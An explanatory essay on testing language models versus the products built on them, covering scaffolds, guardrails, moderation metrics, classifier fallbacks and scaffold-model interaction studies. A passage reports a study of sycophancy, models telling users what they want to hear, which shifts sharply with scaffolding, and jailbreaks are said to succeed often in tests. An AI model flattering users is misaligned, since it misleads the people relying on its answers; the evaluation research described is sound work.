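# Testing Language Models Alone and Testing the Systems Built on Them

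## What counts as the model and what counts as the system

A large language model is a neural network trained on large collections of text to generate text by predicting what comes next. Most people encounter one inside a product, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool, or the software that helps a social network decide which posts to take down. Evaluators can test either the model or the product. Model-based evaluation gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. Systems-based evaluation tests the whole product under conditions like those of its real use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), points out that a large share of evaluation research has gone into models, even though users experience both the benefits and the risks through products. The two kinds of evaluation can lead to different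 conclusions about the same model.

### The parts of a system

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) separates training from everything a product adds while the finished model answers a request: instructions and examples in the prompt, documents fetched by a search step, and tools the model can call. These additions can matter a great deal. In one experiment that Türkoğlu recounts, a model using a searchable copy of Wikipedia from 2016 correctly answered 70% of questions about the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those about the leaders of 2018. Swapping in a different copy changed the answers without any retraining.

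A "model" is the trained network alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a "system" as "an integrated combination of one or more AI models with other components". Its example is a chatbot, which a company makes by combining a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface. People who check the output before it takes effect are also part of the system.

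The scaffold is the software and instructions around a model that determine what input the model receives, which tools it can call and what happens to its output. A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the model that blocks or changes inputs or outputs. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Unlike a guardrail, that training is part of the model's weights, so it goes with the model into every product. A third-party integration is any part that another company supplies or runs, such as a filter, a data source or the model itself. Many businesses rent their model from a host, a company that runs it on its own computers and sells access.

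The deployment context consists of the system's users, their tasks, the rules that apply and the human oversight. The consequences of a fault depend on this context. Singapore AISI gives the example of language models' tendency to make things up. A general-purpose model might make a false claim about history, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and a product that can take actions might pay a refund to the wrong customer.

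### One post on its way through

Social media moderation has most of these parts. Suppose a platform bans threats of violence but exempts obvious jokes, and a user writes to a friend, "Tell me the score before I've watched it and I'll kill you."

The platform's software first collects the post, perhaps because a stranger has reported it. It keeps the post's text but leaves out the thread, in which the friend had been teasing the author about the result of a football final. The software then builds a prompt from the platform's rule on threats, the post, and a request for a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the post is to break the rule. The model returns 0.72.

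That number affects the post only through the platform's thresholds. The platform's software automatically removes posts that score above 0.9, leaves up those below 0.6 and sends the rest to a person. This post falls in between, so it joins a queue and stays up for the moment. The platform also rents a violent-language classifier from another company, which built it without an exemption for jokes. The classifier flags the post, and the platform's software is set to hide flagged posts until someone reviews them. A moderator with several hundred cases waiting reads the post, again without the thread, and removes it. The author receives a notice naming the rule the post was removed under, and appeals. A second moderator reads the whole conversation, sees that the post was a joke and restores it nine hours after it went up.

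The collecting software, the prompt and the threshold make up the scaffold. The rented classifier is both a guardrail and a third-party integration. The policy, the moderators' workload and the two friends belong to the deployment context. Real services, including Bluesky's, arrange the steps in different ways. A typical moderation benchmark covers only a few of the steps.

| Step | What a typical benchmark does with it |
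|---|---|
| Collection | Starts from a ready-made post, often without its thread |
| Instructions and policy | Puts its own wording of the rule to every model |
| The model's output | Tests it |
| Threshold | Asks for a yes or no, or applies one cut-off throughout |
| Outside classifier | Leaves it out |
| Human review | Leaves it out, though human judgements usually serve as the answer key |
| Notice and appeal | Leaves them out |

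The model did tolerably well in this example. Its score of 0.72 indicated doubt, which was reasonable given the text it had. A benchmark that required a yes-or-no answer would probably still have recorded an error, and it would not have recorded the missing thread or the crude outside filter, which caused more of the harm.

### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule. The evaluator sends each task to the model in a fixed format, compares the answers with a reference standard (the set of judgements that count as correct) and combines the results into a score. The reference standard may be beyond dispute for a mathematics problem, but for moderation it is usually the opinion of some human labellers, who might well have judged the football joke differently if they had seen the thread.

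Even at this level, a score can depend on the prompt and on chance. Türkoğlu cites a test in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered 64.3% of trivia questions correctly when it received the questions alone and 71.2% when the prompt also contained worked examples, with the same weights both times. Chance plays a part because at each step a language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or part of a word, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, so two runs of the same test can give different scores. Evaluators commonly run a test several times and report the average.

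In content moderation, the share of correct answers is a poor summary of performance because most posts are harmless. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, only 200 might break the rules.

| | Breaks the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 196 | 356 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,604 | 9,644 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 9,764 posts, or 97.6%. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 98%. Hence the more particular measures:

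- Prevalence is the share of all posts that really break the rules: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flagged: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved it: 160 of 356, or 45%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the model flagged: 196 of 9,800, or 2%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it comes to 0.58. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

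More than half of the flagged posts were acceptable, even though the false positive rate was only 2%. Because the prevalence of rule-breaking posts was low, 2% of the acceptable posts outnumbered 80% of the rule-breaking ones. If the same model is tested on a benchmark in which half of the 10,000 posts break the rules, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same, it flags 4,000 posts correctly and 100 wrongly. Precision rises to 98% and F1 to 0.88, although the model is the same. Benchmark builders have good reason to include many rule-breaking posts, since a test with only a handful would measure recall badly. But the precision they obtain does not apply to a platform where violations are rare.

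The threshold also matters, because raising it generally improves precision and lowers recall. Which to favour is a policy question. Singapore AISI suggests that a hiring tool might put recall first, to avoid missing deserving candidates, while precision may matter more in content moderation. Favouring precision seems right for rude jokes but doubtful for credible threats, where a platform may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one threat.

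### What "performance" can mean

For a model, performance usually means the share of correct outputs. For a system, it can mean several other things, and a product can do well on one and badly on another. It can mean how many tasks the system completes. For software agents, which carry out work in several steps, Singapore AISI recommends counting finished stages as well as finished tasks, and checking whether the agent did what it reported doing. Performance can also mean delay or the cost of each success, since an accurate tool is useless if it is too slow or too expensive. It can also mean the effect on users, such as whether people who used to receive abuse now receive less.

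In moderation, appeals can correct some of the model's errors. Suppose the platform takes down all 356 flagged posts, 196 of them wrongly. If 60 of those 196 authors appeal and moderators restore 50 posts, the model's precision is still 45%, but the system's wrongful removals fall from 196 to 146. Appeals don't correct the 40 violations that the model missed, because authors don't appeal when their posts stay up. The platform will learn of those posts only if other users report them. How much an appeals process repairs therefore depends on which kind of error the model tends to make. It also depends on speed, since the author of the football joke got the post back long after the conversation had ended.

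### Where the model stops

An evaluator who wants to test a model alone often has to choose where the model ends and the system begins. Most evaluators reach a commercial model through its developer's API, an interface through which other programs send requests, so the answers they get reflect the developer's sampling settings and often its filters.

In June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic launched two products on one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user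 gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would flag some harmless requests, and said they trigger in under 5% of sessions.

The response also depends on whether the request comes through an app or the API. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps switch to the weaker model automatically. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason, and the developer decides whether to try another model. Two companies that build on Fable 5 can therefore give their customers different answers to the same question because only one has switched the fallback on.

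Strictly speaking, then, Fable 5 is a system, and the model is the network it shares with Mythos 5, though leaderboards list Fable 5 as a model. Anthropic's testers used Mythos 5 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5 to measure what the public gets. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, the two scored almost the same, with 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose 89 tasks require typing commands into a computer, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 84.3%, with Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. Trials and sessions are different units, but 20.9% is still far above 5%. As with prevalence, the composition of the test probably explains the difference, because command-line work looks more like hacking than everyday use does.

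The 88% figure also depends on software outside the network. The network only generates text, so Anthropic connected it to mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that can run commands. Anthropic had recently switched to this scaffold because its previous one had far more timeouts, which made the scores noisier.

Outside evaluators without access to Mythos 5 had to decide how to score the requests that Fable 5 did not answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes how two benchmarking firms did this. Artificial Analysis kept Opus 4.8's answers and published a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8 filling in and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% under the first rule and 55.56% under the second, which moved it from second place to 94th. On Vals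 AI's overall index, the same change lowered its score by about a fifth of a percentage point. Both GPQA figures are accurate, and a developer can expect roughly the higher one with the fallback enabled and roughly the lower one without it. Neither is enough to determine how much science the underlying network knows.

Setting aside the diverted tasks may not isolate the model's performance, because the classifiers sorted tasks by subject. The evaluators who run Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, tried this and found that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The gap may come as much from differences between the tasks as from differences between the models.

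The filters also change over time. The newsletter article argues that a score without the classifiers describes a version the public cannot use, while a score with them describes something Anthropic can retune at any time. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the same newsletter, Claude Opus 5 hands flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did, but less often. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 allow some searching for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not. The scores on Anthropic's product page for the current version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, were measured with safeguards on unless a note states otherwise. Anyone who compares a Mythos 5 score with a Fable 5.2 score is therefore comparing both the models and their filters, and cannot separate the two effects from the scores alone.

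## Arguments about what a model test can prove

The difficulty of comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5.2 is one case of a general problem, which Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed product, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold (here including the user interface), and C is the deployment context. The paper is about alignment, which is roughly how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want, but the formula applies equally well to accuracy or cost.

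### One model in two clinics

The argument starts from two imaginary products that use the same model to advise on medical decisions, such as whether two drugs can be taken together. Deployment A passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. Deployment B makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and known allergies before it recommends anything. Because both products use the same weights, a test of the weights alone must give them the same result, although B is clearly more careful.

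Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine its value. Deployed behaviour is not identifiable from M, because the same model can behave in two different ways when deployed. A longer or better benchmark would not help. Knowing M would be enough only if S and C stayed the same or made no difference, and Vishwarupe and colleagues think neither is usually true of real products.

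The logic of the non-identifiability argument is sound, but it shows only that a model's benchmark score doesn't determine how well products built on the model perform. The score might still help predict their performance, just as knowing people's heights lets us guess their weights much better, even though two people of the same height can differby 30 kilograms. People who choose a model from a leaderboard are usually betting that scores are predictive in this way, and the argument doesn't show that this is a bad bet.

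No benchmark measures M alone, either. Mythos 5, for example, had to be connected to a scaffold. A benchmark score is f(M, S₀, C₀), where S₀ is the test software and C₀ is a context that usually has no users. The practical question is how well results under S₀ and C₀ predict results under a particular product's S and C.

A model test can understate what a product will do as well as overstate it, so the paper goes too far when it describes lower-level evidence as "only an upper bound" for claims about a higher level. The formula does not imply that products do worse than their models. In the paper's own experiment, changing the instructions raised one model's score for helping users check its answers from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.

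### When the ranking reverses

Suppose a platform has to choose between two models for moderation. The figures in this invented example are the share of posts each model judges correctly.

| | Post alone | Post with its thread | Gain from the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Model B | 74% | 90% | 16 points |

Model A scores 6 points higher than model B on a benchmark of single posts. A platform whose software supplies the thread would do better with B, also by 6 points. Perhaps B is good at following long conversations, which the benchmark doesn't test.

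In statistical terms, there is an interaction between M and S: the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model. Its size here is the difference between the two gains, 16 − 4 = 12 points. A common way to describe such a table is

score = baseline + model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

where the pair effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The baseline is the average of all four cells, 82%. Each model also averages 82% across the two scaffolds, so both model effects are zero. Supplying the thread adds 5 points to the baseline and leaving it out subtracts 5. The remaining 3 points in each cell, up or down, are the pair effect. With these figures, nobody can say which model is better without naming a scaffold.

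If there were no interaction, the thread would help both models equally. A gain of 4 points each would put A at 84% and B at 78%. The benchmark scores would then be wrong for the finished product, but the models' ranking would still be right.

An interaction reverses the ranking only if the weaker model's gain exceeds the stronger model's by more than the initial gap, which is 6 points here. If B gained 8 points from the thread, it would reach 82% and remain behind A. A benchmark ranking is therefore less reliable when the models' scores are close, which is also when a buyer most needs help choosing between them.

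Coding agents provide some of the best data on how large interactions are in practice. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each run pairs a model with a scaffold. Bulut estimated the ability of each pair and divided the variation in ability among the same three sources: model, scaffold and pair. This works only where several models have run in several of the same scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appeared in just one scaffold, so Bulut relied on the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%. On Terminal-Bench, the shares were 91%, 5% and 4%.

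The effect of a scaffold did sometimes depend on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score, 53%, in a coding agent from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. It was less common for a change of scaffold to reverse the order of two models. This happened in 2 of the 15 comparisons where both models had run in the same two scaffolds, and the gaps were small both times.

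Bulut also predicted the scores of runs left out of the analysis. When a model and a scaffold had each appeared on SWE-bench Verified but not together, the average of the model's other runs was off by 7.2 points, compared with 19.3 for the average of all runs. Accounting for the scaffold did not improve the predictions on SWE-bench Verified, and on Terminal-Bench it reduced the error only from 4.9 points to 4.1. For coding agents, then, a model's past results are quite useful for predicting how it will do in a new system.

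This is less reassuring for someone choosing among the leading models. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, with scores from 0.4% to 79.2%. Such a wide range of models inflates the model's share of the variation, just as height predicts weight better in a crowd that includes children. The best current models score much closer together. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 29 pairs of entries at the top of the same leaderboard and could not reliably separate any pair. An average error of 7 points is too large to tell such close models apart. Teams also submit their own runs and choose models and scaffolds to suit each other, so Bulut does not treat the shares as causal effects.

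Interactions can be much larger in tests of safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A scaffold that splits a question among several calls to the model and merges the answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a reversal in rank among four models that handled banking cases. One model complied with the conduct rules more often than the other three when the scaffold included a reviewer (93.6% of cases), but less often than the others when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching (82.1%). The evidence for that interaction is only suggestive, because p = 0.07 and the margins of error overlap between models with adjacent ranks.

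Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report what seems to be the opposite of Bulut's result in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 200 radiology questions to 34 models under six conditions, such as with no outside information or with passages from a search. The condition explained 43% of the variation in accuracy, and the model's family only 9%. But two of the six conditions supplied an explanation written by a clinician who knew the correct answer, which no hospital would have for a real patient. Average accuracy was 94.1% and 92.5% in those two conditions and between 73.5% and 78.1% in the other four, so those two account for nearly all of the difference between conditions. Grouping models by family also understates how much the choice of model matters, because a family includes models of very different sizes. Both Bulut's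 percentages and these depend on which models and scaffolds were compared.

In the radiology study, replacing a simple search with a multi-step search raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%. It also raised the rate of dangerous overconfidence, meaning clinically risky wrong answers that a model gave consistently, from 5.7% to 8.0%. Predicting a system's accuracy well may therefore not be enough to predict the harm it does.

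### Phishing emails and missing context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that context matters in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They were mainly concerned with misuse. Their best example is a phishing email, which might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text could come from an ordinary work email. Only the attachment is malicious, and the person requesting the email doesn't need to show the model the attachment. The only way to make a model refuse every phishing email is to stop it from writing emails at all, which would also prevent people from using it for legitimate marketing.

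Narayanan and Kapoor make similar points about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. For phishing, these include email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

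As with the two clinics, the argument depends on two cases that look identical in a test. If an honest and a dishonest user send the same words, a model that receives only those words has to treat both users alike, however well it was trained. The football joke was a milder problem because the platform could have given the model the thread, whereas a phisher has good reason to hide the context.

Still, many requests contain clues to harmful intent. A careless attacker may ask for an email that will trick a colleague into revealing her password, and a model can refuse that. Software agents may also receive more context than a chatbot. Someone who has one agent write the email, build a fake login page and send the link gives that agent plenty of evidence. The attacker could divide the work among separate sessions, though that would take more time and effort. How much misuse a model can prevent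 therefore depends on how careful attackers are, and we can't learn that from the phishing example.

A defence improves when it has more information. Moving it out of the model's weights is therefore not enough, because a filter that receives the same words as the model lacks the same context. An email scanner can check where a link leads, and a company that reviews a suspicious account can look at hundreds of requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor consider reviewing requests together far easier than judging each one as it arrives.

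The essay's claims are more modest than its title. It describes its argument as weaker for accidents, bias and prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model reads). It excludes overreliance on bad legal or medical advice, where it says studying models makes sense. Even for misuse, it allows exceptions. One is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user intends to do with it, so training models to refuse such requests is important. Another is reproducing memorised copyrighted text.

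They originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery too, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, but absurd to block all emails. Whether a model should refuse therefore depends on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would prevent and how bad the harm is, as well as on whether the model lacks context.

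In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agreed with many of the essay's points but objected to its general claim. O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context, and that deciding where each one belongs takes care.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "property". Narayanan and Kapoor mean that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it. O'Keefe means that changing the model is sometimes a sensible way to reduce harm. Both claims can be true. A carmaker cannot say how safe a journey will be without knowing the driver and the road, but it can still fit better brakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the safety work should be done on the model.

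### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers dealt with components and their uses long before language models existed. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) invokes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's strict view that safety "is an emergent property of the whole system, never of a single component". McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, take a less strict view. They use "downstream safety" for the traditional practice of assessing a product where people will use it. Engineers begin with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace the faults that could cause it. They call most of the safety work done by developers of general-purpose models "upstream safety". These developers test what a model can do, for example whether it can help with a cyberattack, largely without reference to any particular application.

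The same humanoid robot can need different safeguards in different places. In a care home it may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

Engineers sometimes assess a part separately. ISO 26262, an international standard for cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context", and McDermid and colleagues compare analysing one to testing AI models. They have found this kind of analysis difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the front wheels and the rear axle, or only at the back. Working through every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible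 uses than a motor.

What counts as a good result also depends on context. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) can succeed tens of percent of the time in tests of language models. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what a successful jailbreak lets someone do in a particular product.

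McDermid and colleagues describe upstream safety as contributing to downstream safety, but also as a subject in its own right. Model tests could reveal general kinds of failure, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data, which product engineers would then trace through their own systems. If a self-driving car trained on French roads were used in Germany, its engineers would have to ask which signs differ, and whether a difference in size changes how far away the car can detect them. This seems the most sensible division of labour on offer, although the paper presents the method for connecting upstream and downstream safety as a subject for research.

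### The case for testing models anyway

Model tests are repeatable and allow comparisons, since any laboratory can put the same questions to ten models and check another laboratory's results. But ten models, ten scaffolds and ten contexts make a thousand possible systems, and nobody will test them all. Vishwarupe and colleagues take seriously the objection that if every deployment is unique, testing one gives little information about the next.

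Model tests can also be run before most of the products that will use the model exist, which is when a developer has to decide whether to release it. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot reliably get them back, so evidence from finished products would come too late to inform that decision.

A fault in one model can also spread to every product built on it. Suppose a model mistakes friendly expressions in some dialect for abuse, and 200 platforms use it for moderation. One good model test could find the problem before any of them launches. Testing the 200 products separately might duplicate that work, or miss the problem because each platform has few speakers of the dialect. A single product can also have a common mode failure, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues warn of this when the same underlying model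 does a task and provides the safeguard. If a platform uses one model to moderate posts and review appeals, the model may repeat its original mistake on appeal. Using a different model for appeals may not help much if both learned from the same data.

The shared-fault argument is the strongest of these, because separate product tests are poorly suited to finding faults that products share. But the model test still isn't sufficient, because one platform's software might correct the mistake about dialect while another's removes the posts automatically. A model test can therefore reveal a risk to all 200 platforms without showing which of them will harm their users.

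The usual reply to the argument from comparability is that a test can give precise, repeatable results without being valid, that is, without measuring what people use it to draw conclusions about. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined commonsense benchmarks that their designers had reworked to fix flaws. The new versions ranked models largely as the old ones had and did not predict performance on other tasks substantially better. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlate only weakly with clinical performance. Benchmarks also leave some qualities unmeasured. None of the 16 benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited scored whether an answer helps the user verify it.

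System tests are not automatically valid either. A trial of a medical chatbot with healthy students may provide little evidence about elderly patients, and it costs more than a benchmark. As a compromise, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing every model inside the same small set of scaffolds. This keeps the models comparable and brings the test closer to real use, although the results still apply most directly to those scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise recommends using several scaffolds to judge a model. It suggests treating the scaffold as part of what the test measures when judging a deployed product.

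Testing the actual system may also take less work than the objection assumes. Bulut simulated short tests of coding agents in which each result determined the difficulty of the next task. After 25 tasks, the estimate differed from the agent's score on all 500 by an average of 3.2 points, less than half the error of predicting the score from the model and scaffold's other runs. The method depends on knowing how hard each task is, which Bulut could work out from more than a hundred earlier runs. A platform with its own moderation rules would seldom have that many runs to use.

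### What logic settles and what needs data

One model can behave differently in two products, and a model cannot distinguish a phisher from a marketer if both send it the same words. Both points follow from logic, so more capable models will not change them. How often a benchmark leads a buyer to the wrong model is an empirical question, and the answer for coding agents may not hold for moderation. To answer it, researchers need to test several models in the same set of products.

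Evaluating the arguments about misuse requires different data, such as what attackers ask for and what they do after a refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little to show how well their monitoring worked. To measure the danger of shared faults, researchers would need to know which products use which models, and whether those products fail on the same inputs. Researchers can also measure how many harmless requests are refused, but how many are worth refusing to prevent one harmful use is a question of values.

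## Experiments that keep the model and change the software around it

Researchers can test how far a leaderboard score carries over to a product by keeping a model's weights fixed, changing part of the software around it (the prompt, the search step, the tools or the workflow) and measuring the difference. They also do the reverse, swapping the model within a fixed workflow. Neither design is enough alone, because a software change may affect another model differently, and the better model in one workflow may not be better in another.

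### Separating the effects

A full grid, in which every model runs in every scaffold, solves both problems. In *MedicalHarness* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times for a total of 8,025 runs. They divided the scores into the same baseline, model, scaffold and pair effects as before, plus a term for run-to-run variation.

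To compare the sources, they square each effect and sum the squares across the grid. In a complete grid, these sums add up exactly to the total variation, so each source accounts for a definite share of it.

In the invented example of models A and B, which judged posts with and without their threads, the scaffold effect is 5 points in each of the four cells, which contributes 4 × 5² = 100 to the variation. The pair effect is 3 points, which contributes 4 × 3² = 36, and the model effect is zero. The scaffold therefore accounts for 74% of the variation, the pair for 26% and the model for none. But a platform that has already chosen a scaffold still gains or loses 6 points depending on which model it uses. A small share for the model means only that no model is much better on average across the scaffolds in the grid.

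Results in real grids also vary by chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a test in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. If researchers run each pair only once, this noise becomes part of the pair effect and can look like an interaction. Small grids also add uncertainty. Bulut's 81% share for the model on SWE-bench Verified comes from only ten models and ten scaffolds, and refitting the analysis to simulated data gave ranges of 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

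### Changing only the instructions

The easiest part of a scaffold to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions a product places before the user's message. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared four system prompts. One made the model a plain chatbot, another told it to ask clarifying questions first, a third told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and a fourth told it to help the user check the answer by stating its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify them.

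Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical requests under all four prompts, which made 180 transcripts. Twelve of the requests left out information that a good answer needed. Two coders, who did not know which prompt lay behind which transcript, scored each one from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user verify the answer. When they disagreed, the lower score counted. The average scores for the 12 incomplete requests were:

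| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask questions first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan first | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The checking instructions raised Claude's score from 0.42 to 2.00, with all 12 answers at the maximum, and left GPT-4o at 0.33. Someone who compared the three as plain chatbots would choose Llama for this quality, even though Claude is the better choice once the checking instructions are added. The coders also scored how much control the user had over the model's approach. The planning prompt raised Claude's average on that measure from 0 to 1.5, but Llama scored 0 in all 60 of its transcripts.

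The interaction is clear for Claude, but the evidence is limited. Each average comes from 12 transcripts, and Llama's differences could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The scaffolds were only system prompts, without search, memory or tools. The coders looked for features such as a stated confidence level, but nobody measured whether these features helped users catch more mistakes.

GPT-4o's flat score is also puzzling. To illustrate the four prompts, the paper includes a conversation from outside the blinded test, which it scores as a 2. In it, GPT-4o follows the checking instructions and gives its confidence, its assumptions and several ways to verify the answer. GPT-4o can do what the prompt asks at least sometimes, so its 0.33 may reflect the wording or the requests more than a fixed limit of the model.

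Instructions that improve one task can make another worse. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, tested this on two small models with 50 test cases: 20 for extracting details from text, 15 for answering from supplied documents and 15 for following instructions. Replacing the task-specific prompts with a generic "improved" template lowered Llama 3 8B's pass rate from 100% to 90% on extraction and from 93.3% to 80% on the document questions, but raised it by 13 percentage points on instruction-following. Each change amounts to only two test cases, so the exact percentages mean little. Testing parts of the template separately was more informative. The "helpful assistant" wrapper had no effect, and the harm came from general rules that conflicted with the task's requirements.

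On some tests, the wording of the prompt hardly matters. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, describes a trial of several prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of one set-up varied about as much. A GPQA question already contains everything the model needs, and the prompt mostly affects how the model presents its answer. The checking instructions, by contrast, called for something Claude usually left out.

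### Changing only the model

IOAgent is a tool that works out why scientific programs on supercomputers are slow to read and write data. Ordinary software divides the log of a program's file activity into parts, and a search step finds relevant research for each part. A language model then diagnoses the parts and merges the diagnoses two at a time. Egersdoerfer, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *IOAgent*, tested this workflow with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on about 40 logs whose problems experts had labelled. The accuracy score was 0.641 with GPT-4o and 0.513 with Llama, but the utility scores were nearly the same, at 0.609 and 0.607.

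The utility scores are based on rankings, so a small gap between them does not mean that a good workflow makes the weaker model almost as useful as the stronger one. For each log, GPT-4o ranked the diagnoses from four tools, and each tool's score was (4 − rank) ÷ 3, averaged over the logs. A difference of 0.128 is therefore a little over a third of a place in the ranking, not a 12.8-point difference in the share of correct diagnoses. The definition of utility also excluded factual accuracy, so a wrong diagnosis could still rank as useful.

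The nearly equal utility scores also hide differences between kinds of log. The Llama version scored higher on ten deliberately simple programs (0.694 against 0.565) and lower on the nine logs from real applications (0.565 against 0.639), which better represent the tool's intended use.

The study also includes a comparison with the model held fixed. ION, an earlier tool, sends its questions to GPT-4o directly, without IOAgent's other steps. The accuracy scores fill three cells of a small grid:

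| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ION | 0.380 | Not tested |
| IOAgent | 0.641 | 0.513 |

Changing the workflow raised GPT-4o's score by 0.261, about twice the difference between the two models in IOAgent. The weaker model in the better workflow ranked above the stronger model in the simpler workflow. Because one combination of model and workflow has no score, we can't tell whether the better workflow helps GPT-4o more than it helps Llama.

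### Agents in different scaffolds

A scaffold has more opportunities to affect an agent than to affect a chatbot, because it handles every step the agent takes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models were more accurate with BrowserUse, which controls a browser through automation software, while OpenAI's models were more accurate with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The team also built a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with specialised ones. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing published research and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, although it usually cost more.

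Some scaffold effects are artefacts of the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold for an airline customer-service benchmark included real test questions among its worked examples, and excluded that scaffold's results. In another benchmark, the instructions were to return a blank if agents couldn't find an answer, while the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models lost marks because they explained why they had no answer. Both problems would count as scaffold effects in a grid, but neither would help a buyer judge a product.

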